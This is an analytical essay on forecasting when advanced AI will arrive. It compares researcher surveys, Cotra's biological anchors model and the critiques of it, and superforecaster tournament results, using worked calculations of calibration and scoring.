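| Survey | People | Reply rate | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
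| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported the date for tasks and openly described leaving out the date for occupations as biased. A reader who saw only the date for occupations would have thought that researchers had become much more doubtful.

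Both dates then moved much earlier within fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues added four publication venues to the survey in 2023, but participants from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the full sample, so the new venues do not explain the shift.

The narrower forecasts moved far less. Thirty-two tasks, such as assembling Lego and writing a bestselling novel, appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On average, their dates came forward by one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later, while the date for AI being able to do every task came forward by thirteen years. The researchers may have concluded that one method could handle many tasks, which would affect the distant date most. Or they may have been guessing about the distant date and changed their guess when the mood changed.

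The most recent survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but participants answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the main figures. Of 19,874 people invited, 2,052 replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. The date for every task was 18 years away, in 2042, compared with 45 years away in 2016. By late 2026, the opinions behind the 2042 date were nearly two years old.

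### How the 2016 milestones turned out

None of these surveys can be checked against the arrival of human-level AI, but the 2016 participants also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones. In 2023 Alexander compared the median dates with events. He graded the list as best he could, but called it "hard and subjective" to decide when AI had first achieved something. Some cases were fairly clear. For example, three judges agreed that the program Pluribus had met the poker milestone in 2019, the year the researchers had expected. The researchers had also expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that they were right to the year.

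His overall verdict was "just right". He counted six milestones that were reached before their median forecast date and six that were reached after it or were overdue. He found that only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, had missed the date by which the researchers were 90% sure it would be reached.

By the dates Alexander prints, eight or nine milestones were late and six were early. Three arrived six months to a year late, five more were overdue by the end of 2022, and a ninth was due in 2023. Two of the early ones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, are doubtful because he lists them as unreached when he discusses the 2022 survey. Graders also differ on when a milestone was reached. Alexander says AI could write simple Python code in 2021, whereas 80,000 Hours says perhaps 2023 and definitely by 2024.

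Alexander was right to include overdue milestones, because counting only the milestones already reached makes the forecasts look too late. But 21 of the 32 milestones had median dates in 2024 or later, and those of the 21 not yet reached are also informative. The table groups all 32 by the date the researchers gave.

| Median date given in 2016 | Milestones | Reached by 2023, as Alexander judged |
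|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 9 | 4 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 4 | 1 |
| 2026 | 15 | 6 |
| 2036 or later | 4 | 0 |

A calibrated group would have seen at least half of the first nine by the end of 2022, and four is close to that. For the fifteen dated 2026, suppose that each had the same chance of arriving every year, with even odds over the ten years. The number expected within seven years would be

$$15\times\left(1-0.5^{0.7}\right)\approx 5.8,$$

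and Alexander counts six. As a judgement of the overall pace up to 2023, "just right" holds up well, or fairly well if the two doubtful milestones drop out and leave four.

But the researchers, like a weather forecaster who always gives the long-run average, had little idea which milestones would come first. By 2023 AI had reached 44% of the milestones with the earliest dates and 40% of those dated 2026, so the dates barely separated the two groups. Fifteen milestones had a median date of exactly 2026, ten years after the survey, which looks more like a round number than fifteen separate estimates.

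### The same questions six years later

The 2022 participants did much worse on the same 32 milestones. Alexander found that nine had arrived before the median date and none after it. The lack of late arrivals isn't evidence against their forecasts, because the earliest median date was 2024 and no milestone could have been late by 2023. But the participants had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. With 32 milestones, a calibrated group would expect about three such surprises at most.

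But those eight or nine cases are not independent. Five came from ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years. Another three, including poker, had happened before the survey began, yet the researchers placed them three to five years in the future. Those three errors reflect ignorance of existing AI, although Alexander allows that some participants may have thought they had misunderstood a question about something AI could already do.

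He suspects that researchers choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Platt's law, a joke named after Charles Platt, holds that people always place transformative AI about thirty years away. In the six years between the surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if researchers had kept the same waiting time. A forecaster who believes the chance is the same every year would also push dates back, so the movement alone does not prove a mistake. The forecast of 2027 for poker was a mistake, because a program had already beaten champions three years before researchers gave that date.

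If Alexander is right, the 2016 dates may have been good partly by luck. Researchers who said "about seven years" in 2016 looked prescient when AI reached the essay milestone in 2023, but others who gave a similar wait in 2022 looked foolish. Whether AI researchers seem well calibrated or prone to predicting late dates therefore depends on which survey is cited.

### The milestones due in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a full regrading of the 2016 list since Alexander's. If the forecasters were calibrated, seven or eight of the fifteen milestones they dated to 2026 should have arrived by the end of that year. Alexander counted six as of 2023, so two more would make eight. If most of the remaining nine have arrived, the dates given in 2016 for these milestones were too late.

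Other forecasts provide some evidence for this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that progress was faster than AI experts had expected. He says he underestimated it too. But his comparison covers newer forecasts by other people, so it can't replace a grading of the 2016 list.

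The researchers surveyed in 2016 look furthest off on mathematics. They expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, in 2051, and to prove theorems fit for a top journal in 2066. By 2022 the dates had moved to 2027 and 2037. In 2024, as Grace and colleagues note, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That does not meet either milestone, but it makes 2051 look decades too late. The researchers' dates for Angry Birds and for folding laundry passed without success, so their forecasts were too early for some kinds of task and too late for others.

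### Who replies, and what a group can hide

In the 2024 survey, nine out of ten people invited did not reply. Suppose that those who replied gave an event a 50% chance by some date, and that the others would have given it 40%. The average for everyone would be

$$0.1\times 50\%+0.9\times 40\%=41\%,$$

and adding more replies from the same kind of person would not correct it. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2023 and found none large enough to affect the results much. Only 7.6% of participants had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, which is evidence that enthusiasts and campaigners did not dominate the sample. It also means that most participants were answering a question to which they had given little thought.

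The forecast date also depends on who is invited to take the survey. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who did so in North America. A conference that drew more authors from one region could therefore shift the headline date even if no researcher's forecast changed. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 survey also think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues used to find participants.

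In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. This is a reason to expect that a survey date would come earlier if more company researchers replied, though 25 interviews cannot show by how much.

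Even a perfect sample would reveal little about any one researcher, because individual answers range from the next few years to centuries away, and people who tend to give early dates can cancel out people who tend to give late ones. The shift from 2061 to 2042 also doesn't show that individuals changed their minds, since only 45 of the roughly 740 participants in 2022 had taken part in 2016.

Measuring whether one person tends to forecast too early or too late requires that person's own forecasts, and in 2023 each participant gave dates for only four of the narrower tasks. Even if the tasks were independent, a calibrated participant would have a 1 in 16 chance of seeing all four achieved after the dates to which they had given even odds. If all 2,778 participants were calibrated, well over a hundred would be expected to get this result and appear to forecast too early.

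## Cotra's biological anchors and the dispute over who was right

Few of the researchers in Grace's surveys had thought hard about when AI would overtake people. Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, worked on the question for about a year before posting her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using brains and evolution as comparisons, and then projected when somebody could afford it. Those comparisons gave her method its name, "biological anchors".

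Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050, and by 2025 some people in the field were calling it a serious mistake. Nobody can yet check the date itself, but Cotra wrote down her assumptions as numbers, so critics can check some of them before transformative AI arrives.

Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. The economy now grows by 2% to 3% a year, so growth would have to reach 20% to 30%, fast enough for the economy to double within four years. This definition is more demanding than most definitions of AGI.

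### From a brain to a date

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explains Cotra's model for general readers. An AI model learns by trial and error, and every try uses computing power. The total needed for training therefore depends on how large the model is and how long each try takes.

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would have to be about ten times as large as a human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient. It is harder to settle how long each try would have to be. A model can learn to write essays by practising one sentence at a time, which takes little compute. If it could learn to do science only by attempting whole projects that last weeks, each try would take far more compute. Reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis.

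Cotra considered short, medium and long tries, and added other comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. The largest was the computation performed by all animals in the history of evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

Round numbers illustrate how Cotra got from computation to a date. She estimated that a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> calculations in 2020. Karnofsky puts the cost of training a brain-sized model on long, hard tasks at roughly a million trillion dollars, which at that price implies about 10<sup>35</sup> calculations. That is a trillion times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

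Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed about as often. Each of these gives 0.4 halvings a year. Suppose somebody will eventually pay a trillion dollars for the training run. The cost then has to fall by a factor of a million, which takes

$$\frac{\log_2 10^{6}}{0.4+0.4}\approx 25\text{ years},$$

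so the run becomes affordable in about 2045.

Cotra's full model repeats this kind of calculation for the whole range of possible requirements, with spending growing over time. The probability for a given year is the share of that range that somebody can afford by then. This is only the probability that the training run is affordable, and a company would still need time to carry it out.

### Conservative and aggressive settings

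Cotra also gave the earliest and latest medians she found plausible and called them "most aggressive" and "most conservative". The figures below come from her report as quoted in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022), a critique of Karnofsky's forecast.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
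| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

(Cotra later gave her 2020 figure for 2036 as roughly 15%.)

Cotra's conservative median is forty years later than her best guess, while her aggressive one is only ten years earlier. A reader of the critique warned against treating the two as the ends of a confidence interval, since Cotra never defined them that way. They result from different assumptions, and anyone who calls 2090 conservative should be able to say which assumptions are cautious and why.

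The calculation above shows how much the assumptions matter. The next table uses the same trillion-dollar budget and falling price of computing, but varies the amount of computation needed and how fast algorithms improve.

| Calculations needed with 2020 methods | Need halves every 2.5 years | Need halves every 16 months | Need falls to a third every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>33</sup> | 2037 | 2032 | 2027 |
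| 10<sup>35</sup> | 2045 | 2037 | 2030 |
| 10<sup>37</sup> | 2053 | 2043 | 2033 |

At Cotra's rate of progress, a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by about eight years, while an error in the rate can move it by fifteen. Most early critics attacked the comparisons with brains and evolution, which look strange, rather than the rate of algorithmic progress, which looks like a technical detail.

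Karnofsky asked whether the model was too aggressive or too conservative. It could be too aggressive if computing power isn't the main obstacle, for example because researchers can't find a way to give an AI system millions of tries at science. It could be too conservative if researchers discover cheaper ways to train, or if AI that falls short of transformative earns enough money to speed up the work. He reports that Cotra thought the model was probably too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative about dates more than fifty years away.

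Karnofsky thought the model was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, but he kept his own forecast close to Cotra's because he preferred to err on the conservative side. This use of the word surprised one reader, who thought the conservative assumption was an early arrival, since that is the safe one to plan by. Karnofsky seems to have meant that he was being cautious about making an extraordinary claim.

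### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Yudkowsky published a long imaginary dialogue attacking the whole method. It begins with a real forecast from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from what scientists knew about the retina, extended the trend in computer hardware, and concluded that strong AI would come in about 2010. In 2008 a supercomputer reached the speed he had named, so his hardware forecast was excellent, but strong AI did not follow.

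Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on three factors: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. A forecaster can project the first, but Yudkowsky thought we know almost nothing about the third. An accurate hardware projection can't make up for ignorance of the other two factors.

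He also argued that the brain is a poor guide to what AGI requires. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do a vast number of things at once, while a computer chip can do billions of steps a second in sequence. Someone who understood intelligence well enough could therefore build AGI with less computation than the brain uses, while someone who understood it badly might need far more.

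This argument supports very wide error bars, but it doesn't by itself show whether 2050 is too early or too late. The Moravec example even suggests that such forecasts tend to give dates that are too early. Yudkowsky had a separate reason for expecting an earlier date. He thought people would search hard for new methods, and that if existing ones were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better one first. He said his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050, but gave no probabilities.

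Karnofsky replied later that month. He saw the model as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" the date, as he put it in the title of one post. He argued that if even a crude, expensive way of training transformative AI is likely to become affordable this century, then transformative AI is likely this century, and cleverer methods could only bring it forward. He did not think he had a better estimate that would justify ignoring Cotra's, though he allowed that somebody else might.

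Karnofsky also said that Cotra's work had made his own timelines longer, because it weakened some arguments for early dates that he had found persuasive. He thought it had probably made other people's timelines shorter. A model with a median of 2050 moves someone who expected 2035 later and someone who expected 2090 earlier, so we can learn little from its influence about whether it leans early or late.

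If the model is a bound, Yudkowsky's objection is weaker, but so is the defence of the model, because a bound that allows AI to come much sooner does not support a median of 2050. Cotra presented 2050 as a median, and in 2020 it was close to her own view after considering everything else.

### Ten years earlier within two years

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her new median was the same year as the "most aggressive plausible median" in her earlier report.

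The first reason she listed was a change in what AI would have to do. In 2020 she had imagined that a transformative model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it might be enough for AI to automate most of AI research. If researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, for example, AI assistants that made the field move ten times faster would cut that to one year.

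This change also made the anchors that require less compute more plausible. Cotra had thought transformative AI might need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which could require training on very long tasks. Programming has many short steps and plenty of examples to learn from, so an AI that only had to speed up AI research might not need such training. But she didn't think researchers had found a way to teach AI to learn new skills that efficiently without using a lot of compute.

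Other reasons were that larger models had kept improving and that progress on some tests had outpaced forecasts. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which makes a difference of about four years in the simple calculation above.

Cotra was unsure whether she had moved her dates far enough. She thought admitting a large change might make people doubt her earlier judgement, which gave her a reason to update slowly. On the other hand, most of her friends expected AI soon, she heard constant criticism that her dates were too late, and she spent little time imagining slow progress. She called putting numbers on timelines "kind of insane and stressful", and readers saw a sign of this in her giving 10% to arrival by 2026 but only another 5% to the next four years.

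### The input that went wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander reviewed the model. He drew on John Crox's assessment of a later version that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023. Crox compared Davidson's and Cotra's inputs with Epoch AI data for 2020 to 2025.

Cotra had done well on the amount companies would spend and on the price of computing. She had done badly on algorithms. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%, a tripling. When we combine computing power and algorithms into "effective" computation, the amount used to train the largest models grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while the forecasts had implied 3.6. Measured in doublings, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall:

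$$\frac{\ln(3.0/1.3)}{\ln(10.7/3.6)}\approx 0.77.$$

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of programs that recognise images. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to reach a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a well-defined test but nobody can yet test a transformative model. She said some readers would want to adjust towards faster progress instead.

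In the simple calculation, that adjustment moves the date from 2037 to 2045. The adjustment looked cautious, and Cotra gave sensible reasons for it. Later research found that progress looks much slower on easy tasks, where people have already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones. Image recognition was an easy task by then, so the adjustment moved the date in the wrong direction.

One early warning came from a reader of Cotra's *Two-year update*, who commented that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year and asked whether she still assumed two and a half years. Cotra did not give a simple increase in that rate as a reason for moving her median, although she did expect more investment to speed up research. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also guessed that the rate was too low. He objected that Cotra had treated it as a single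 fixed number, which made her final distribution too narrow. If she had given the rate a wide range, more of her probability would have fallen on early dates.

Crox found that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Epoch's figures replace the old ones. Alexander sees this as a credit to Cotra's approach, since correcting one or two inputs in 2020 would have produced a forecast close to what many experts believe now. But AI has not yet become transformative, so he is comparing one forecast with another. The errors in the inputs are firmer evidence against 2050 than the change in expert opinion, because people have measured those errors.

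In late 2025 a defender of the model argued instead that its dates were too late mainly because Cotra had left out how AI would speed up AI research before becoming transformative. When Davidson added this effect, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. Alexander replies in effect that this acceleration had barely begun by 2026, so it can't explain why progress had already been faster than forecast. Both omissions could still matter, the acceleration for the years to come and the other for the years up to 2025.

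### The quarrel of 2025

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He said that Open Philanthropy and people close to it had held bad timelines for bad reasons, and that these beliefs had controlled funding and crowded out saner ones. His main example was Cotra's median of thirty years. He invited people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong.

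The stakes were high because Open Philanthropy probably supplied most of the money in AI safety, as Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* (2022), his first review of the model. Yudkowsky was unimpressed that the foundation had also conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared this to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who, just as the passengers start moving towards the lifeboats, tells them there is a 10% chance of trouble within the week.

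The defender of the model agreed that a thirty-year median was a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's view in 2020. He denied that it had much effect on grants for technical research, because people prefer to prepare for AGI arriving early, when their work is more likely to make a difference. He added that almost everyone else at the time thought AGI was much further away, and he thought the foundation deserved credit for taking seriously a real chance of AGI within two decades.

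In 2017, one participant asked eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their forecast distributions. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a middle value of 2034. Cotra's date of 2050 would have been late for that group, though early by the standards of almost any other.

Other replies questioned whether anyone could call 2050 wrong yet. One commenter said a median around 2050 was still reasonable under Cotra's definition, which requires the economy to grow at 20% to 30% a year, and gave 2045 as their own median. Much of the dispute was about AGI, which could arrive years before the economy grows that fast.

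In another thread on the same dispute, Yudkowsky had referred to a "doctrine" of AGI in 2050, and a commenter answered with a comparison from life insurance. In 1990, a 52-year-old American woman had a median life expectancy of another thirty years, to 2020, but about 5% of such women died by 2005. Nobody would call the insurer's table a doctrine of death in 2020, and an early death would not refute it.

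Cotra's median, like the median in an insurer's mortality table, is the middle of a wide range and not a prediction of a single year. Her model put 10% on the training run being affordable by 2032 and 22% on its not being affordable even by 2100. But an insurer has records of millions of deaths to show that the table is calibrated. Cotra had nothing similar to show that her median was in the right place, and the width of her range doesn't show it either.

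### What a bolder forecast would score

One of Cotra's friends argued in the same thread that the gap between her and her critics was smaller than it looked. She had given 15% to AGI by 2036, and the friend guessed that people with shorter timelines might have said 40%. Under the log score, which rewards a forecaster for the probability given to what happened, the person who said 40% would gain on her by

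$$\ln\frac{0.40}{0.15}\approx 0.98$$

if AGI arrives by the end of 2036. If it doesn't, that person would lose to her by

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.60}\approx 0.35.$$

The table gives the same comparison for other forecasts. The last column shows how likely arrival would have to be for the bolder forecaster to expect a better score than Cotra.

| Chance given to AGI by 2036 | Lead over Cotra if it arrives | Lead over Cotra if it doesn't | Break-even chance |
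|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.51 | −0.13 | 20% |
| 40% | +0.98 | −0.35 | 26% |
| 70% | +1.54 | −1.04 | 40% |
| 90% | +1.79 | −2.14 | 54% |

A lead of 0.98 means that the evidence favours the bolder forecaster by 2.7 to 1, which is useful but far from proof that Cotra was foolish. Even someone who had said 90% would lead by only 6 to 1, and would have risked losing by 8.5 to 1. Yudkowsky published no probability for 2036, so the table cannot include him. Another critic thought Yudkowsky's public statements implied a median of around 2028 to 2030. If so, he would do worse than Cotra if AI capable of destroying humanity came after 2037, which the critic considered about as likely as not.

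The years that have passed so far provide little evidence about which of Cotra's forecasts was better. Her 2022 forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2026, while her 2020 model gave about a 5% chance that it would be affordable even by 2028. If 2026 ends without transformative AI, that will favour the 2020 forecast, but by a likelihood ratio of at most 1.11 to 1. Measured progress in algorithms is much stronger evidence, and it favours the 2022 forecast.

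### A poor method and a poor date

Yudkowsky objected mainly to the method, and even the model's defender called it the worst way to predict timelines except for the others people had tried. He was most worried by the assumption that human technology lags behind nature by about the same amount in different fields. Cotra had used this assumption to estimate AI's efficiency relative to the brain, and he thought the written support for it was thin.

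David Schneider-Joseph found a sharper problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had compared, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the AI algorithms of 2020, so they would have come out much the same in 2000 or 2040. At the rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed, algorithms become 256 times more efficient in twenty years. Misdating the comparison by twenty years moves the simple forecast ten years earlier or later.

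The method could have such a flaw and still produce a good date. Yudkowsky could also be right that 2050 was too late without having had a good way to know it. He expected a new approach to AI to make the calculations obsolete, and Alexander judges that none had done so by 2026. Progress came faster than Cotra forecast largely because existing methods improved quickly.

If transformative AI arrives in 2050, Cotra's median will have been exactly right, even though algorithms improved about four times as fast from 2020 to 2025 as she assumed. Another mistake, perhaps too low an estimate of the computation needed, would have cancelled out her error about algorithms.

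## Forecasters with proven records

The dispute over Cotra's median was partly about whose judgement to trust. One option is to trust people who have already made accurate forecasts about other things. Superforecasters are people who did well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within a few years. If their skill carries over to AI, their dates should count for more than most people's.

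### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much.

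Rose Hadshar and the institute collected the tournament's AI dates. For one question, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. For another, they forecast the date of "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many expert fields, solve job-interview programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from 100 hours of play. The table gives each group's medians.

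| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 | 2029 to 2100 |

About thirty superforecasters answered these questions, but only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom and only nine answered the one about advanced AI. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was fourteen years later than the experts', so most people would have called the superforecasters the conservative group.

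The institute also put some of the superforecasters' forecasts into Cotra's model, keeping her estimate of how much computation transformative AI would need. The chance that somebody could afford a training run of that size by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. Computing power and algorithms together later improved faster than even Cotra had assumed, so the superforecasters' inputs were probably less accurate than hers.

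### Late on AI, early on climate technology

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened. Three of the AI questions were about scores on the tests MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

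| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad question was about a date, so its probabilities are PIT values. The superforecasters' value was 0.023 and the AI experts' was 0.086, both near the end of the scale that indicates a late-leaning forecast.

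Both groups expected too little, but the AI experts did better on all four questions. Dividing their probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome, and multiplying the results, gives

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65.$$

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the AI experts by 65 to 1. But better language models raised all four results together. If the outcomes carry only as much information as two independent ones, the ratio is about 8 to 1, and if they carry only as much as one, it is less than 3 to 1.

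Jacob Steinhardt found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, according to Sarma and colleagues. He tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, and both experts and superforecasters expected too little progress. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The experiment also used MATH, so its results partly reflect the same unexpected progress on that test.

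By contrast, the tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

So the same superforecasters expected progress too late in AI and too early in climate technology. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore come partly from a habit of expecting technology to advance quickly.

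### What a tournament score rewards

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

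The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. On questions like these, someone who habitually expects little to change will score well. The same habit can cause large errors over longer periods. Suppose a breakthrough has a 2.5% chance of arriving in any half-year, and a forecaster always says 1%. Over a hundred independent questions of this kind she expects one breakthrough and will on average see two or three, a difference that luck could easily explain. Over twenty years, her figure and the correct one compound to

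$$1-0.99^{40}\approx 33\%\quad\text{and}\quad 1-0.975^{40}\approx 64\%.$$

Her short-run record would look fine, and her chance of arrival within twenty years would be about half what it should be.

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

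This is weaker evidence against carry-over than it sounds, because 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes correlations look smaller. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15, which is roughly the smallest correlation detectable in a sample of 169 people. Only a few of the questions were about AI, and the outcomes of those few were linked.

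The correlation also concerns risk rather than dates, and two people who both expect AGI in 2035 can disagree about whether it will be safe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear weapons, so their estimates may reflect a general outlook more than a view about when AGI will arrive. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of forecasters' short-run accuracy with their AGI dates, which is the comparison that matters most here.

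A survey after the tournament gives a more direct reason for doubt. Superforecasters and experts estimated, without prizes, how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year. One question called this transformative AI and set a deadline of 2070, while the other described only the growth and set a deadline of 2100. The median superforecaster gave 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100, and the median expert gave 16% and 10%. Any growth spurt before 2070 is also before 2100, so consistent answers would have produced a median for 2100 at least as high as the one for 2070. As in Grace's surveys, a change of wording was enough to produce contradictory answers, even among forecasters with a record of accuracy.

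Shortly before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described existential risk as a field with slow feedback and few good proxies for long-run outcomes.

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including the one about Bostrom. If he has affirmed by then that AGI exists, the result will favour the AI experts' 9% over the superforecasters' 1% by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, which would be only weak evidence for a late date.

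### The AI panel and its dates

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May 2026.

That wave defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The panellists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did.

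The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Both dates assume the condition is met, so the unconditional dates would be later. A person who held the experts' median views would think AGI only 40% likely by 2050, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For an even chance overall, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If the conditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches that level in about 2057.

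Superforecasters now gave a slightly earlier date than experts, although in 2022 their date had been fourteen years later than the experts'. The events and participants differ, so this doesn't measure how far anyone's views moved. LEAP did measure that, by asking in both 2025 and 2026 how much AI would affect society by 2040. On its scale, level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, by 0.39, to 7.89.

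### How long a task AI can do

LEAP also asked about a measure of AI progress that can be checked without waiting decades. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

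For a task that takes a person *t* hours, a curve of this kind can take the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}},$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. If *h* is one hour and *k* is 1, the model has an even chance on a one-hour task, an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. The hours refer to human working time, and the model itself may take much less or much more. Since the tasks are all software tasks, a long horizon is also weak evidence that a model could do a nurse's job, or even a lawyer's.

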